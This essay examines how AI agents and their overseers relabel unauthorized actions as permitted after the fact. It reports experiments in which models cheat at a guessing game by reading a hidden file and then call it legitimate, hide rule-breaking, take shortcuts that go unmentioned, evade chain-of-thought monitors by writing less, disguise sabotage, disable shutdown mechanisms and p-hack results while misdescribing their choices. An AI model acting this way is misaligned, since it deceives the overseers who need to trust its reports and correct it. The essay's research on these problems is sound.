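In another investigation, a model judged its own action more leniently than it judged the same action as an outside observer. Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number by guessing, with replies of "higher" or "lower" that were wrong 30% of the time. The source code of the game's program showed which file held the number, and the model read that file in about 77% of runs. Researchers then continued the conversation and asked whether reading the file had been legitimate. The model said yes 80% of the time. When they asked the same model to judge the case as an outside observer,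 it never called the action legitimate.

The model could evidently see the problem, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain its first-person verdict. The difference may have other causes. A model may know more about its own reasons than about a stranger's and so judge itself more leniently, although that hardly explains a fall from 80% to zero. It may also tend to stay consistent with what it has already written. Neither cause would make the first-person verdict more reliable. But both verdicts came after the action, so the test can expose a rationalization at t2 but can't establish what the model believed at t1.

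A reviewer could apply the same test to permission by giving a fresh copy of the model the user's instructions and the log of actions, without the agent's explanation, and asking which actions the instructions covered. If the fresh copy consistently excluded machine 6 while the agent insisted that it was covered, the reviewer would have reason to doubt the agent's label. The test would work less well on a vague instruction such as "clean up the old test machines". It also requires the original instructions, so it fails if only the agent's version of them survives.

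Rerunning a case with altered facts can also reveal reasons that an agent's explanation underplays. In one experiment, investigators asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's fundraising email. An internal file said that a client used the company's product to monitor and target people. The model often added a warning for investors, and the investigators asked it to justify each edit. Almost every justification mentioned protecting investors or complying with the law, while fewer mentioned ethics. Yet removing the human-rights problem from the file cut the warnings from 65% of runs to 35%, whereas stating that investors faced no risk cut them only to 54%. The stated reasons did influence the model, but it gave the most prominence to obligations, which sound most like authority to act. An agent explaining an overreach is likely to show the same tendency.

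Investigators can disagree about what such experiments mean. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* reports that, after an unexpected response from a tool, Gemini 3 recognized an explicit rule and a way to comply with it, but broke the rule, hid this from the user and generated plausible justifications. The post on model forensics cites what looks like a similar case, in which Gemini 3 Pro broke an instruction to use only one tool after that tool had become corrupted. Telling the model what to do if the tool failed eliminated the behavior, which the post treats as evidence of a benign explanation. That may be right about the motive, but the original instruction still prohibited the action, and showing that the model would follow a more complete instruction does not establish that it had permission.

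The post lists ten suspicious behaviors for which a closer look suggested a benign explanation. These cases are a good reason not to infer intent from an action alone, but investigators who are used to finding benign explanations may also explain away real misconduct. The post stresses that the same behavior can fit many motives, and that a capable misaligned model would probably act where it could plausibly deny bad intent.

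Forensics is also slow, and it requires recreating the incident. Investigators need at least a transcript and a snapshot of the files, and even these may not be enough if the agent used outside services that have since changed. A change meant to test one factor can also alter another. In the guessing game, presenting the task as a casual game instead of a serious evaluation reduced cheating from about 77% to 57%. But the casual version also led the model to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged some cheating, so the drop may understate the effect of removing the evaluation framing.

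### Why explanations are becoming harder to check

Investigators usually start by reading the chain of thought to find explanations to test. But newer models may reveal less there. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol by having a monitor answer questions about what each model had done, such as whether a hint had influenced the model's answer. When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less and left out evidence the monitor needed. In several tests, the gap largely closed when Astra wrote more.

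Some of the remaining difference looks like rationalization. In one set of health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". In coding tasks that a model could complete only by bypassing a constraint, Sol was more open about doing so, whereas Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code modularization (splitting a program into separate parts). OpenAI finds this wording "consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning" but does not consider it proof of deliberate concealment.

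Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules there, such as alternating capital and small letters. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a short word), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the earlier GPT-5.5 1.7%. In a separate test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When OpenAI mentioned that this monitor was watching, without asking Astra to evade it, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught fewer attacks. A monitor that also read the actions still caught every successful attack.

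Seeing an agent's actions isn't always enough to tell whether they were permitted. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to carry out a hidden act of sabotage during a normal coding task. In one run, Astra sent a request to an unmonitored copy of a model and falsely presented this as a permitted test, alongside genuine work. A log of actions cannot refute that kind of description. The monitor had access to both the reasoning and the actions but did not rate the change suspicious enough to flag. This is a single example, and OpenAI had ordered the deception. A monitor built to catch as much as possible missed almost no sabotage in that test when it had access to everything.

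OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning that a task requires. When Astra had to solve hard mathematics problems secretly while writing software, a monitor with full access always detected this. The result is less reassuring about rationalization than about long, complicated plots, because an agent needs very little reasoning to decide that a user would probably not mind.

Penalizing bad reasoning during training can remove the evidence of a behavior without removing the behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not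 penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A reviewer who relied on the chain of thought would have seen a large improvement, because detecting the unmentioned shortcuts required evidence from outside the model's own account.

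## How do the people overseeing agents relabel actions?

The people overseeing an agent can also relabel its actions. When the agent's own account is unreliable, a reviewer will usually turn to these people, who may include the user who gave the instruction, the manager who deployed the agent and the investigator who examined the incident. A manager may avoid saying that an agent exceeded its mandate because that could mean admitting they gave it too much access. A user who gave a loose instruction, such as "clean up the old test machines", can decide later what it covered.

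Much of this relabeling is probably sincere. In psychology experiments, people misremember what they expected, judge decisions by their results and defend choices they never made. None of the experiments described here involved AI agents, so they indicate how an overseer's account can go wrong but not how often it does.

### Remembering what one expected

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports experiments in which students read a short passage about an unfamiliar event. One passage described the fighting between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the passage, while others also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one. All the students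 then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

In one group of students, those who had read no outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several passages. In every one, students who had read an outcome rated it likelier than those who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Most of the reported outcomes were false, so the students were not simply recalling history.

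The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read of a British victory gave more weight to a remark that British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses" than students who read of a Gurka victory did. Similarly, a user who learns that an agent has deleted seven idle machines might remember a passing complaint about wasted capacity as the main point of the conversation and the three machine names as examples.

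Asking people to ignore the outcome made little difference. When Fischhoff told students to answer as though they did not know what had happened, they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who had not been told it did. In another experiment, students who had been told the outcome guessed the estimates of others who had not. They made much the same error, and they gave more reasons for their answers than students who had not been told an outcome.

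Fischhoff also describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao, just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the USSR. Weeks or months later, they tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The researchers could detect this only because they had kept the original estimates. An overseer who tries to recall what an instruction meant has no such record to check against unless somebody wrote the meaning down.

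Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, from 2021, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The successful replication had 890 participants and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Hindsight bias is therefore a reason to distrust an overseer's memory, but we shouldn't assume a fixed distortion of about ten points.

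### Judging permission by the result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the result provides no new information about the decision. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had faced the same odds in both cases.

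Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have affected their ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated the successful decisions higher on average.

The original study was small, and each student saw both versions of a case, so some remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. The effect was larger than in the original, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, it was still 0.64.

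Participants had the odds on the page, so this bias does not depend on misremembering them. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, also found that hindsight and outcome independently affect how people evaluate decisions. An overseer who remembers the instruction perfectly could therefore still be too lenient about a breach that did no harm.

Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is sometimes useful evidence. If a reviewer does not know what a decision-maker knew, a disaster is a reason to suspect carelessness. Lost work on machine 6 is therefore a reason to ask whether the agent checked the machine before deleting it, but it is not evidence of whether the user had allowed the deletion. Yet the user may sincerely feel that the request covered the deletion if the machine turns out to have been empty, and insist that the agent had no right to touch it if it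 held a week of a colleague's work.

The second reaction can be as false as the first. After a bad result, an overseer may deny having authorized an action that the instruction covered, leaving the agent or its developer with the blame. A dated copy of the instruction would expose this too.

Outcome bias also affects which actions people examine. Baron and Hershey observe that they don't usually set up inquiries into policies that turned out well. An agent could exceed its mandate many times without harm, and its overseers might come to treat this as normal without deciding to allow it.

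### Defending a choice one did not make

People can also give reasons for a choice they didn't make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked 120 people to choose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph that the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including swaps that people mentioned only later raised this to at most 26%.

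Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found them no different from the others in confidence, detail or emotion. Some participants cited a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, so the real reason had not always disappeared. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews confirmed the effect was real and that participants had not simply been afraid to mention something odd.

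An agent's report could work like the swapped photograph. If it begins "As you asked, I cleared the unused machines", it slightly changes the instruction the user wrote, and the user may then explain why they wanted the changed version. Users are likely to care more about their own work than about a stranger's face, so they may be harder to fool. However, participants in the experiment did not notice more swaps when the two faces looked less alike. *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, a study of investments and pensions, reports that across this research many people miss such changes, even when researchers account for attention and engagement. A reviewer who wants to know what the user meant should therefore show the user the original instruction before the agent's version.

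### Answering for a decision already made

Overseers might take more care if they knew they would have to justify themselves. Whether this helps depends partly on whether they think before or after they take a position. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on four disputed policies, including capital punishment. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous, while others expected to defend them to another participant. Some wrote down their thoughts before taking a position and others only afterwards.

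People who had not yet taken a position and did not know their audience's views tended to consider objections and weigh several sides. Those who had already taken a position put most of their effort into defending it. Those who knew the audience's views in advance often just shifted their own toward them. Everyone who had to defend an answer knew from the start that they would be questioned, so expecting questions was not enough to make people self-critical. They were self-critical only if they also did their thinking before committing to a position.

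The defensive reaction, called post-decisional bolstering, involves "generating reasons why you're right and your critics are wrong" (Government Executive, 2017). It can also lead to worse decisions. Tetlock and colleagues cite an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a skeptical board. A manager who chose to deploy an agent and must explain what it did is in a similar position.

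*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the evidence on when accountability reduces bias, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse. A chapter from the US National Academies cites that review in concluding that accountability is "no panacea". The 1989 experiment suggests asking overseers of agents for their reasons before they approve an action, because asking them after machine 6 is gone why it was acceptable to delete it mostly invites a defense.

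### What a click on a permission prompt proves

Many overseers do approve actions beforehand, but with very little thought. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to allow each command before running it. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Most commands are probably safe, so approving nearly all of them isn't necessarily careless, and users may reject a plan because it is poor rather than because it goes too far. Still, the gap suggests that people read plans more closely than individual prompts.

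Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through the session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

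If an overseer approves every acceptable command and, like the testers, 86.4% of the dangerous ones, an approval is only 1/0.864, or about 1.16, times as likely for an acceptable command as for a dangerous one. A reviewer who initially gave a command a 50% chance of being acceptable should raise this only to 54% on learning that somebody clicked "approve", or to 51% if the click came after 50 prompts.

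Anthropic published these numbers in support of its own product, an automated check that replaces most of the prompts. It reports that the check stopped far more of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. The approval and rejection rates come from real use, but they do not measure how many of those decisions were right.

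An approval click is evidence that the user permitted the command shown in the prompt, and an agent that runs exactly that command has not gone behind the user's back. The click is much weaker evidence that the user understood the command or considered it part of the task, and it does not cover the next command of the same type. An overseer who clicked by reflex and later writes "I reviewed the deletion and approved it" is relabeling the click as a considered decision. The log will seem to confirm this account because it records the approval but not how carefully the overseer reviewed the command.

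Standing permissions raise a similar problem. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without an approval prompt. Many of these rules allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything. After an incident, an overseer could cite such a rule and truthfully say it was already in place. But a user who wrote the rule to avoid interruptions had not decided that the agent could delete a colleague's machine.

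Anthropic found signs of the same gap in real work when it had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. The rate in ordinary use is likely to be much lower, since all of these sessions had been flagged. Even so, anyone who treated manual approval as proof of authorization would have misread some of these sessions.

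### What the law requires of later approval

In agency law, ratification is an honest way for a principal to accept an unauthorized act. Chapter 4 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* sets conditions for ratification that would also be useful for AI agents, whether or not the law applies to them. The most important is knowledge of the material facts. Under section 4.06, a ratification does not bind someone who lacked that knowledge and was unaware of lacking it.

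Suppose the user accepts the deletion of machine 6 because the agent reported that it was empty, and it later turns out that the machine held a colleague's unsaved work. The approval should not stand, because the user lacked a material fact and didn't know they lacked it. The approval should stand if the user knew that nobody had checked the machine and replied "fine, leave it" anyway, because someone who knowingly approves without the facts accepts the risk that they are unfavorable. A company that applied this rule would need to record what the overseer had seen when approving, as well as the approval itself.

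A principal must also ratify the whole of a transaction or none of it. The user could not keep the money saved by deleting the machines and disown the loss of the colleague's work. Ratification can be explicit, or it can be implied by conduct that justifies a reasonable assumption of consent, such as knowingly keeping the benefits of a deal. Implied ratification is harder to apply to AI agents, because overseers often keep working with what an agent has produced without having decided whether to approve its actions.

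A company measuring how often its agents overreach should still count acts it later ratified. If it recorded them simply as "authorized", its measured overreach rate would fall whenever its managers became more forgiving.

### Why courts reject reasons supplied later

US administrative law, which governs the decisions of government agencies, is stricter about late explanations. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from converting shares they had bought during its reorganization into shares of the new company on the same terms as other shareholders. The Commission based its order on earlier court decisions about the duties of people in such positions, but the Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support it. In court, the Commission's lawyers also defended the order by citing the Commission's experience with reorganizations.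 The Court refused to uphold the order on that ground because the Commission had not relied on that experience when it issued the order.

The Commission then reissued the order with reasons drawn from its experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947. Critics can fairly call the first ruling a formality that delayed the order by four years. But the second order was a new decision with its own date and reasons, so people could challenge it directly, and nobody had to pretend that those reasons had supported the first order.

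The Court applied the rule again in *DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security decided to end DACA, a program that protected many people brought to the United States as children from deportation, saying the program was unlawful. After a lower court found this explanation inadequate, a new secretary wrote a memorandum in 2018 that kept the decision and added policy reasons. The Supreme Court held that the department could explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision for new reasons, but could not add new reasons to the old decision.

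Justice Kavanaugh disagreed, arguing that the rule exists to stop lawyers from inventing justifications during a lawsuit and does not prevent the head of an agency from giving a fuller official explanation. The majority replied that the reasons for the rule apply no matter who offers the late justification. The majority's version is safer for people overseeing AI agents, because a manager with full authority over an agent is as likely to be influenced by hindsight as a lawyer is, and may have more to defend.

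Under a similar rule, a reviewer would judge an agent's action by the instructions and reasons on record at t0. An overseer with a better reason could still use it to authorize the next action, or to accept this one openly. But people often have good reasons that they never write down. Government agencies must document their decisions, while users seldom explain their requests to a coding agent, so applying the rule rigidly would count many reasonable actions as unauthorized.

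A reason recorded at the time of a decision can also be false. In 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said the Department of Justice had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal records showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that Commerce officials had looked for another department to request it before the Justice Department did. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court concluded that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back.

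The Chenery rule alone could not have caught this, because Ross gave the reason together with the decision. Earlier messages exposed it. The Court rejected the explanation even though it found that the evidence could reasonably support adding the question. Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before overturned an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. Courts are normally reluctant to inquire into officials' motives, and this inquiry required extensive disclosure of internal documents. An overseer of an AI agent could create the same problem by deciding to let the agent act and then writing a respectable goal into its instructions. The instructions would predate the action, so only even earlier records would show that the overseer added the goal after making the decision.

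### Do investigators explain misconduct away?

An investigator who did not approve the action has less to defend, but may still prefer an innocent explanation. Developers often investigate their own models. Anthropic's first account of its models' access to real systems, for example, relied too heavily on the models' own statements. Researchers outside the company may have grown used to finding that a model was confused.

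Many alarming cases have turned out to be innocent. In one of the ten collected in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, models solving mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the behavior disappeared when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over finishing the problems. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results after a search returned fake, defamatory material about Anthropic. The model had apparently taken the material for an attempt to hijack it, which its training had taught it to ignore.

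These examples were collected to illustrate that innocent explanations are common, so they can't be used to estimate the share of alarming incidents that are innocent. The post also acknowledges that real misconduct would be especially hard to prove. Observers are already skeptical, partly because of past sensationalism about AI, so proving a true case would take much more evidence than dismissing a false alarm.

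An agent can also act from an innocent motive without having permission. The post's list includes Claude Mythos Preview, which completed tasks by methods that users would not have endorsed. Anthropic traced this to an excessive drive to finish the user's task. If the investigator concludes only that the agent "was trying to complete the user's task", a manager may read this as a finding that the user had authorized the methods. The report should cover the agent's motive and the user's authorization separately.

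Developers could measure whether their investigators are biased towards finding models innocent. The post suggests preparing two models that take the same bad action, one deliberately and the other by mistake, and checking whether an investigation incriminates only the first. One version uses a payment task in which the correct recipient and a planted one have email addresses that differ by one letter. One model is instructed to divert money to the planted address. The researchers alter the other model's records so that the planted address appears correct. An investigator who cleared both models would be excusing deliberate misconduct, and one who accused both would be treating a mistake as misconduct.

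## Why is a hypothesis chosen after the results weak evidence?

People who look for a reason after the event will often find one, whether or not it is the right one. An overseer who searches a mandate for a clause that covers the deletion of machine 6, after the machine is gone, is much like a scientist who looks for a hypothesis to fit data already collected. The scientist's case is better understood, and simple arithmetic shows how much such a search weakens the evidence.

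### Presenting a late hypothesis as an early one

Kerr (1998) coined the term "HARKing", short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", for presenting a hypothesis based on the results as though it had come first. Forming hypotheses from data is a normal part of research, and a researcher who openly says that an idea came from the results is not HARKing. Similarly, ratifying an agent's action, which means openly approving it afterward, differs from relabeling it as authorized all along.

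*The Costs of HARKing* (Rubin, 2022) distinguishes three variants of HARKing. A researcher may construct a new hypothesis after seeing the results, retrieve one word for word from earlier literature, or suppress one that they held beforehand. An overseer can do any of these with a mandate. In the virtual-machine case, the overseer could invent the purpose of clearing unused machines, retrieve an old policy about saving money, or leave out the three machine names.

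Kerr lists twelve possible harms of HARKing, several of which concern the strength of the evidence. HARKing can turn a false positive, an apparent effect produced by chance, into a theory that is hard to dislodge. It lets researchers take unjustified statistical license, disguises after-the-fact explanations as predictions, and promotes theories that could not have failed the test they seem to have passed. It also hides what did not work, discourages people from looking for other explanations, and makes them less open to surprising findings. It can lead researchers to adopt new theories that are too narrow and keep old ones that are too broad. Kerr also worries that it gives students a false picture of science, encourages fudging elsewhere, and violates basic ethical principles.

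Kerr suspected that these costs exceed the benefits but conceded that the question needed research and debate.

### Why one analysis can be enough to mislead

Scientists often judge a result by its p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as statistically significant. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests and none of the effects is real, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reader who sees only the significant result, presented as a test of the original hypothesis, will think the chance of a false positive was 5%.

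Selective reporting raises the false-positive rate even if a researcher doesn't report the best result every time. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, consider a procedure that tests six unrelated outcomes, reports the one with the smallest p-value 80% of the time, and otherwise picks one at random. With no real effects, its false-positive rate is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.95⁶), or about 22%. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used simulations to show that undisclosed flexibility in collecting and analyzing data can push the rate far above 5%.

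Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that this can happen even if the researcher runs only one analysis and doesn't intend to cheat. Let y be the data, φ the choices an analyst makes, such as whom to exclude and which groups to compare, and T the resulting test. In a preregistered study, the researcher computes T(y; φ) with φ fixed in advance. A researcher who is "fishing" computes the test for many values of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken believe that researchers more often compute T(y; φ(y)), a single test whose details depend on the data.

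A p-value describes how often a procedure would produce such a result across all the datasets that could have occurred. With different data, the researcher would have made other reasonable choices and might have found a significant result that way instead. If a researcher looks at 20 charts and runs just one test, on the most striking difference, the false-positive rate is still close to 64%.

One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study by Beall and Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy replied to criticism that they had set out to test exactly this hypothesis, and cited an earlier paper as proof. Gelman and Loken accept this. But the hypothesis did not determine whether to combine red with pink, and a difference in pink shirts alone would also have fitted the theory. Nor did it determine which days counted as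 peak fertility. Beall and Tracy used days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle, while a similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest.

A broad goal in an agent's mandate has the same weakness. If the principal wrote "reduce waste" before the agent acted but nobody specified what counted as waste, the overseer can decide that after seeing what the agent deleted.

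Fixing the details of a hypothesis before collecting new data makes for a much harder test. Gelman and Loken describe how Nosek, Spies and Motyl found a large, significant relationship between political attitudes and perception, then repeated the study with a predetermined analysis before publishing. The second study had a better than 99% chance of detecting the effect if the first estimate was right, but it produced a p-value of 0.59.

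Preregistration sets such details in advance, but Gelman and Loken doubt that it would suit most of their own projects, because they could never have formed their most important hypotheses without first looking at the data.

### Counting the clauses in a mandate

The same arithmetic applies to an overseer who searches a mandate for permission. In a made-up example, a company gives an agent a mandate with ten loose clauses, such as "keep cloud costs down" and "prevent outages", and each clause has a 15% chance of seeming to cover any given unauthorized action. If the clauses are independent, the chance that at least one seems to fit is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%.

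Suppose also that an overseer can find a supporting clause for 98% of authorized actions. Finding one then raises the odds that the action was authorized by a factor of only 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2. A reviewer who initially put the probability of authorization at 50% should raise it to about 55%.

Suppose that the agent had to name one clause before acting, and the reviewer considers only that clause. If the named clause fits 95% of authorized actions and 15% of unauthorized ones, a fit multiplies the odds that the action was authorized by 0.95/0.15, or about 6.3. The same reviewer should move from 50% to about 86% confidence. A few more authorized actions will fail the check because the agent named the wrong clause.

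The independence assumption exaggerates the difference because real clauses overlap. For example, "keep cloud costs down" and "avoid waste" cover many of the same actions. If all ten clauses covered the same actions, searching through them would be no more likely to produce a false fit than checking one. But an overseer willing to stretch the wording can push each clause's chance of a false fit well above 15%.

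The calculation also assumes that the agent did not pick the clause to fit a particular unauthorized action. An agent that has already chosen a command can search all ten clauses before naming one, which brings the chance of a false fit back to 80% even though the record predates the action. Scientists face the same problem when their data already exist. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that preregistration protects against selective analysis only if the data do not yet exist when the researcher commits to a plan.

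### When a late hypothesis may still be good evidence

Rubin argues that critics have exaggerated the harm of HARKing. Suppose a researcher has some students eat an apple every day for a week, measures several outcomes and finds that their mood improved. The researcher then finds an existing theory that vitamin C improves mood, along with evidence that apples are rich in it, and writes the paper as though they had predicted the improvement from the start. Readers can still judge how plausible the hypothesis was from the earlier theory and evidence alone, then update that judgment with the new result without counting the result twice, even if the paper misled them about when the researcher thought of the idea.

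Kerr had objected to a version of this defense, arguing that reconstructing an unbiased judgment after seeing the result may be "difficult or even impossible". Fischhoff's experiments support this objection, since students could not ignore an outcome even when told to. Rubin answers that hindsight may distort a researcher's private beliefs, but that scientists have to justify their hypotheses publicly, with reasons others can check.

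This defense is only partly convincing, because readers can check whether a published reason is sound but not how many other reasons the researcher would have accepted. If the apple-eaters had slept better instead, the researcher could have searched for a theory about sleep. Rubin points out that readers can criticize a failure to correct for multiple tests without knowing when the hypothesis arose, but they can do this only if the paper discloses what the researcher measured and tried. The defense is strongest when the supporting theory is well established and the researcher has published all the data and analyses.

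Rubin also considers it premature to blame HARKing for the number of studies that fail to replicate. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites a large 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies reported significant results but only 36% of the replications did. That gap is consistent with selective analysis, but it does not show how much HARKing contributed.

### Where the comparison with authorization fails

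Whether apples improve mood does not depend on when somebody thought of the idea. Researchers can test a late hypothesis on new students, and if it keeps passing, its origin matters much less. Authorization, however, depends on what the principal had granted at t0. A rule written after the deletion of machine 6 may be sensible, but no later test can turn it into permission for that deletion. Rubin's defense therefore does not extend to permissions invented afterwards, and a reviewer has to consider when a permission arose.

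The same difference can also help an overseer. If a clause already in force at t0 plainly covered the deletion, the deletion was within the mandate even if nobody thought of that clause until later. (Agency law, which tests for reasonable belief, may require more.) The overseer can then read the clause instead of estimating odds. The odds matter when the wording is too loose to settle the question.

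The problem can be worse with agents than in science, because an agent that has read its mandate can choose unauthorized actions that some clause will seem to cover, while a researcher who hopes to publish a result can't change how apples affect mood. The 80% in the invented example would be too low for such an agent.

### Do AI agents search for favorable results?

Agents that analyze data can make the same choices as human researchers, but much faster. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents data from a simulated 2,000-person trial of an employment program that had no effect on any outcome. The agents could choose the outcome, follow-up date, participants to include and analysis details. In the prompt, the researchers asked for a "compelling, defensible finding" and encouraged exploration. If the agents had chosen their analyses without looking at the data, about 5% of their findings should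 have been statistically significant. The actual shares were 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, 74% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol and 98% for GPT-6-Luna.

These agents may not have intended to mislead anyone. The prompt asked them to discuss the exploratory nature of the finding, and a team looking for ideas might reasonably want the most striking pattern. The error is presenting that pattern's p-value as if the agent had chosen the test in advance.

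Gunsilius and colleagues also developed a way to detect such selection, which relies on the fact that an agent, unlike a human scientist, can start again with no memory of the first attempt. They draw random subsamples of the data and run the agent's original analysis on each. They then separate the subsamples in which its p-value is at least as low as the one the agent reported from those in which it is higher. Fresh copies of the agent, given the original prompt, choose their own analyses on both kinds of subsample. If p is the reported p-value, and a₁ and a₀ are the shares of favorable and unfavorable subsamples in which the copies choose the original analysis again, the corrected p-value is

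p′ = p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀).

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often either way, a₁ = a₀ and the p-value does not change. In the simulated trial, Luna chose its original analysis again in 10.1% of favorable subsamples and 0.31% of unfavorable ones. A test that used the correction and allowed for the limited number of reruns reduced Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to 5.1%.

Correcting for selection afterwards made real effects harder to detect. When the researchers added a moderate real effect on employment, a test specified in advance detected it in 78.8% of datasets, while the corrected test found a significant result in 49.5%.

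Luna also gave a misleading account of its own choices. In another task, a user who claimed to work for a pro-immigration think tank asked it for the most compelling finding about immigration and support for welfare. After its first analysis, Luna tried other outcomes, called this a "breadth check", and denied that it was changing its model because of the results. It then picked one of six outcomes because "it has the clearest negative estimate". On reruns, copies of Luna chose that analysis in 79 of 500 favorable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavorable ones, which shows that the choice depended on the results. The finding remained significant after the correction, which raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030.

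A reviewer could adapt this method to claims about permission by giving fresh copies of an agent its mandate and asking them to find clauses that permit actions the principal had clearly ruled out. If the copies found a clause for 80% of those actions, the clause the agent found for machine 6 would be very weak evidence that it had permission.

Agents do not always select favorable results. On data from a well-known study of minimum wages, Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to lead with the most statistically compelling of about 30 results, and reruns showed no sign of selection. But the same model reported false positives in 74% of the simulated trials, so good behavior on one task does not reliably predict good behavior on another.

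Some agents try to correct for the number of tests they ran, but this does not solve the problem. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests, and correcting for them raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. Gunsilius and colleagues argue that a valid correction must also cover the analyses an agent would have run if the data had looked different, which is Gelman and Loken's point about forking paths. In the simulated trial, the agents never reported the corrected p-value as their main result.

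An agent's starting beliefs can also guide its search. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents opposing beliefs about four scientific questions but told all of them to analyze the data rigorously. The agents tended to reach conclusions that matched their assigned beliefs. One agent with anti-immigration views took a negative association as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. An agent with pro-immigration views found nearly the same association, attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Either choice can be defensible, and 86% of the final analyses passed review by another AI model. A reviewer who saw only the final analysis would have had little reason to suspect selection.

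Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced the effect on immigration with Sonnet 4.6, but not with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. Luna resisted an assigned belief, but it still selected results when a user wanted a compelling one, reporting false positives in nearly every simulated trial.

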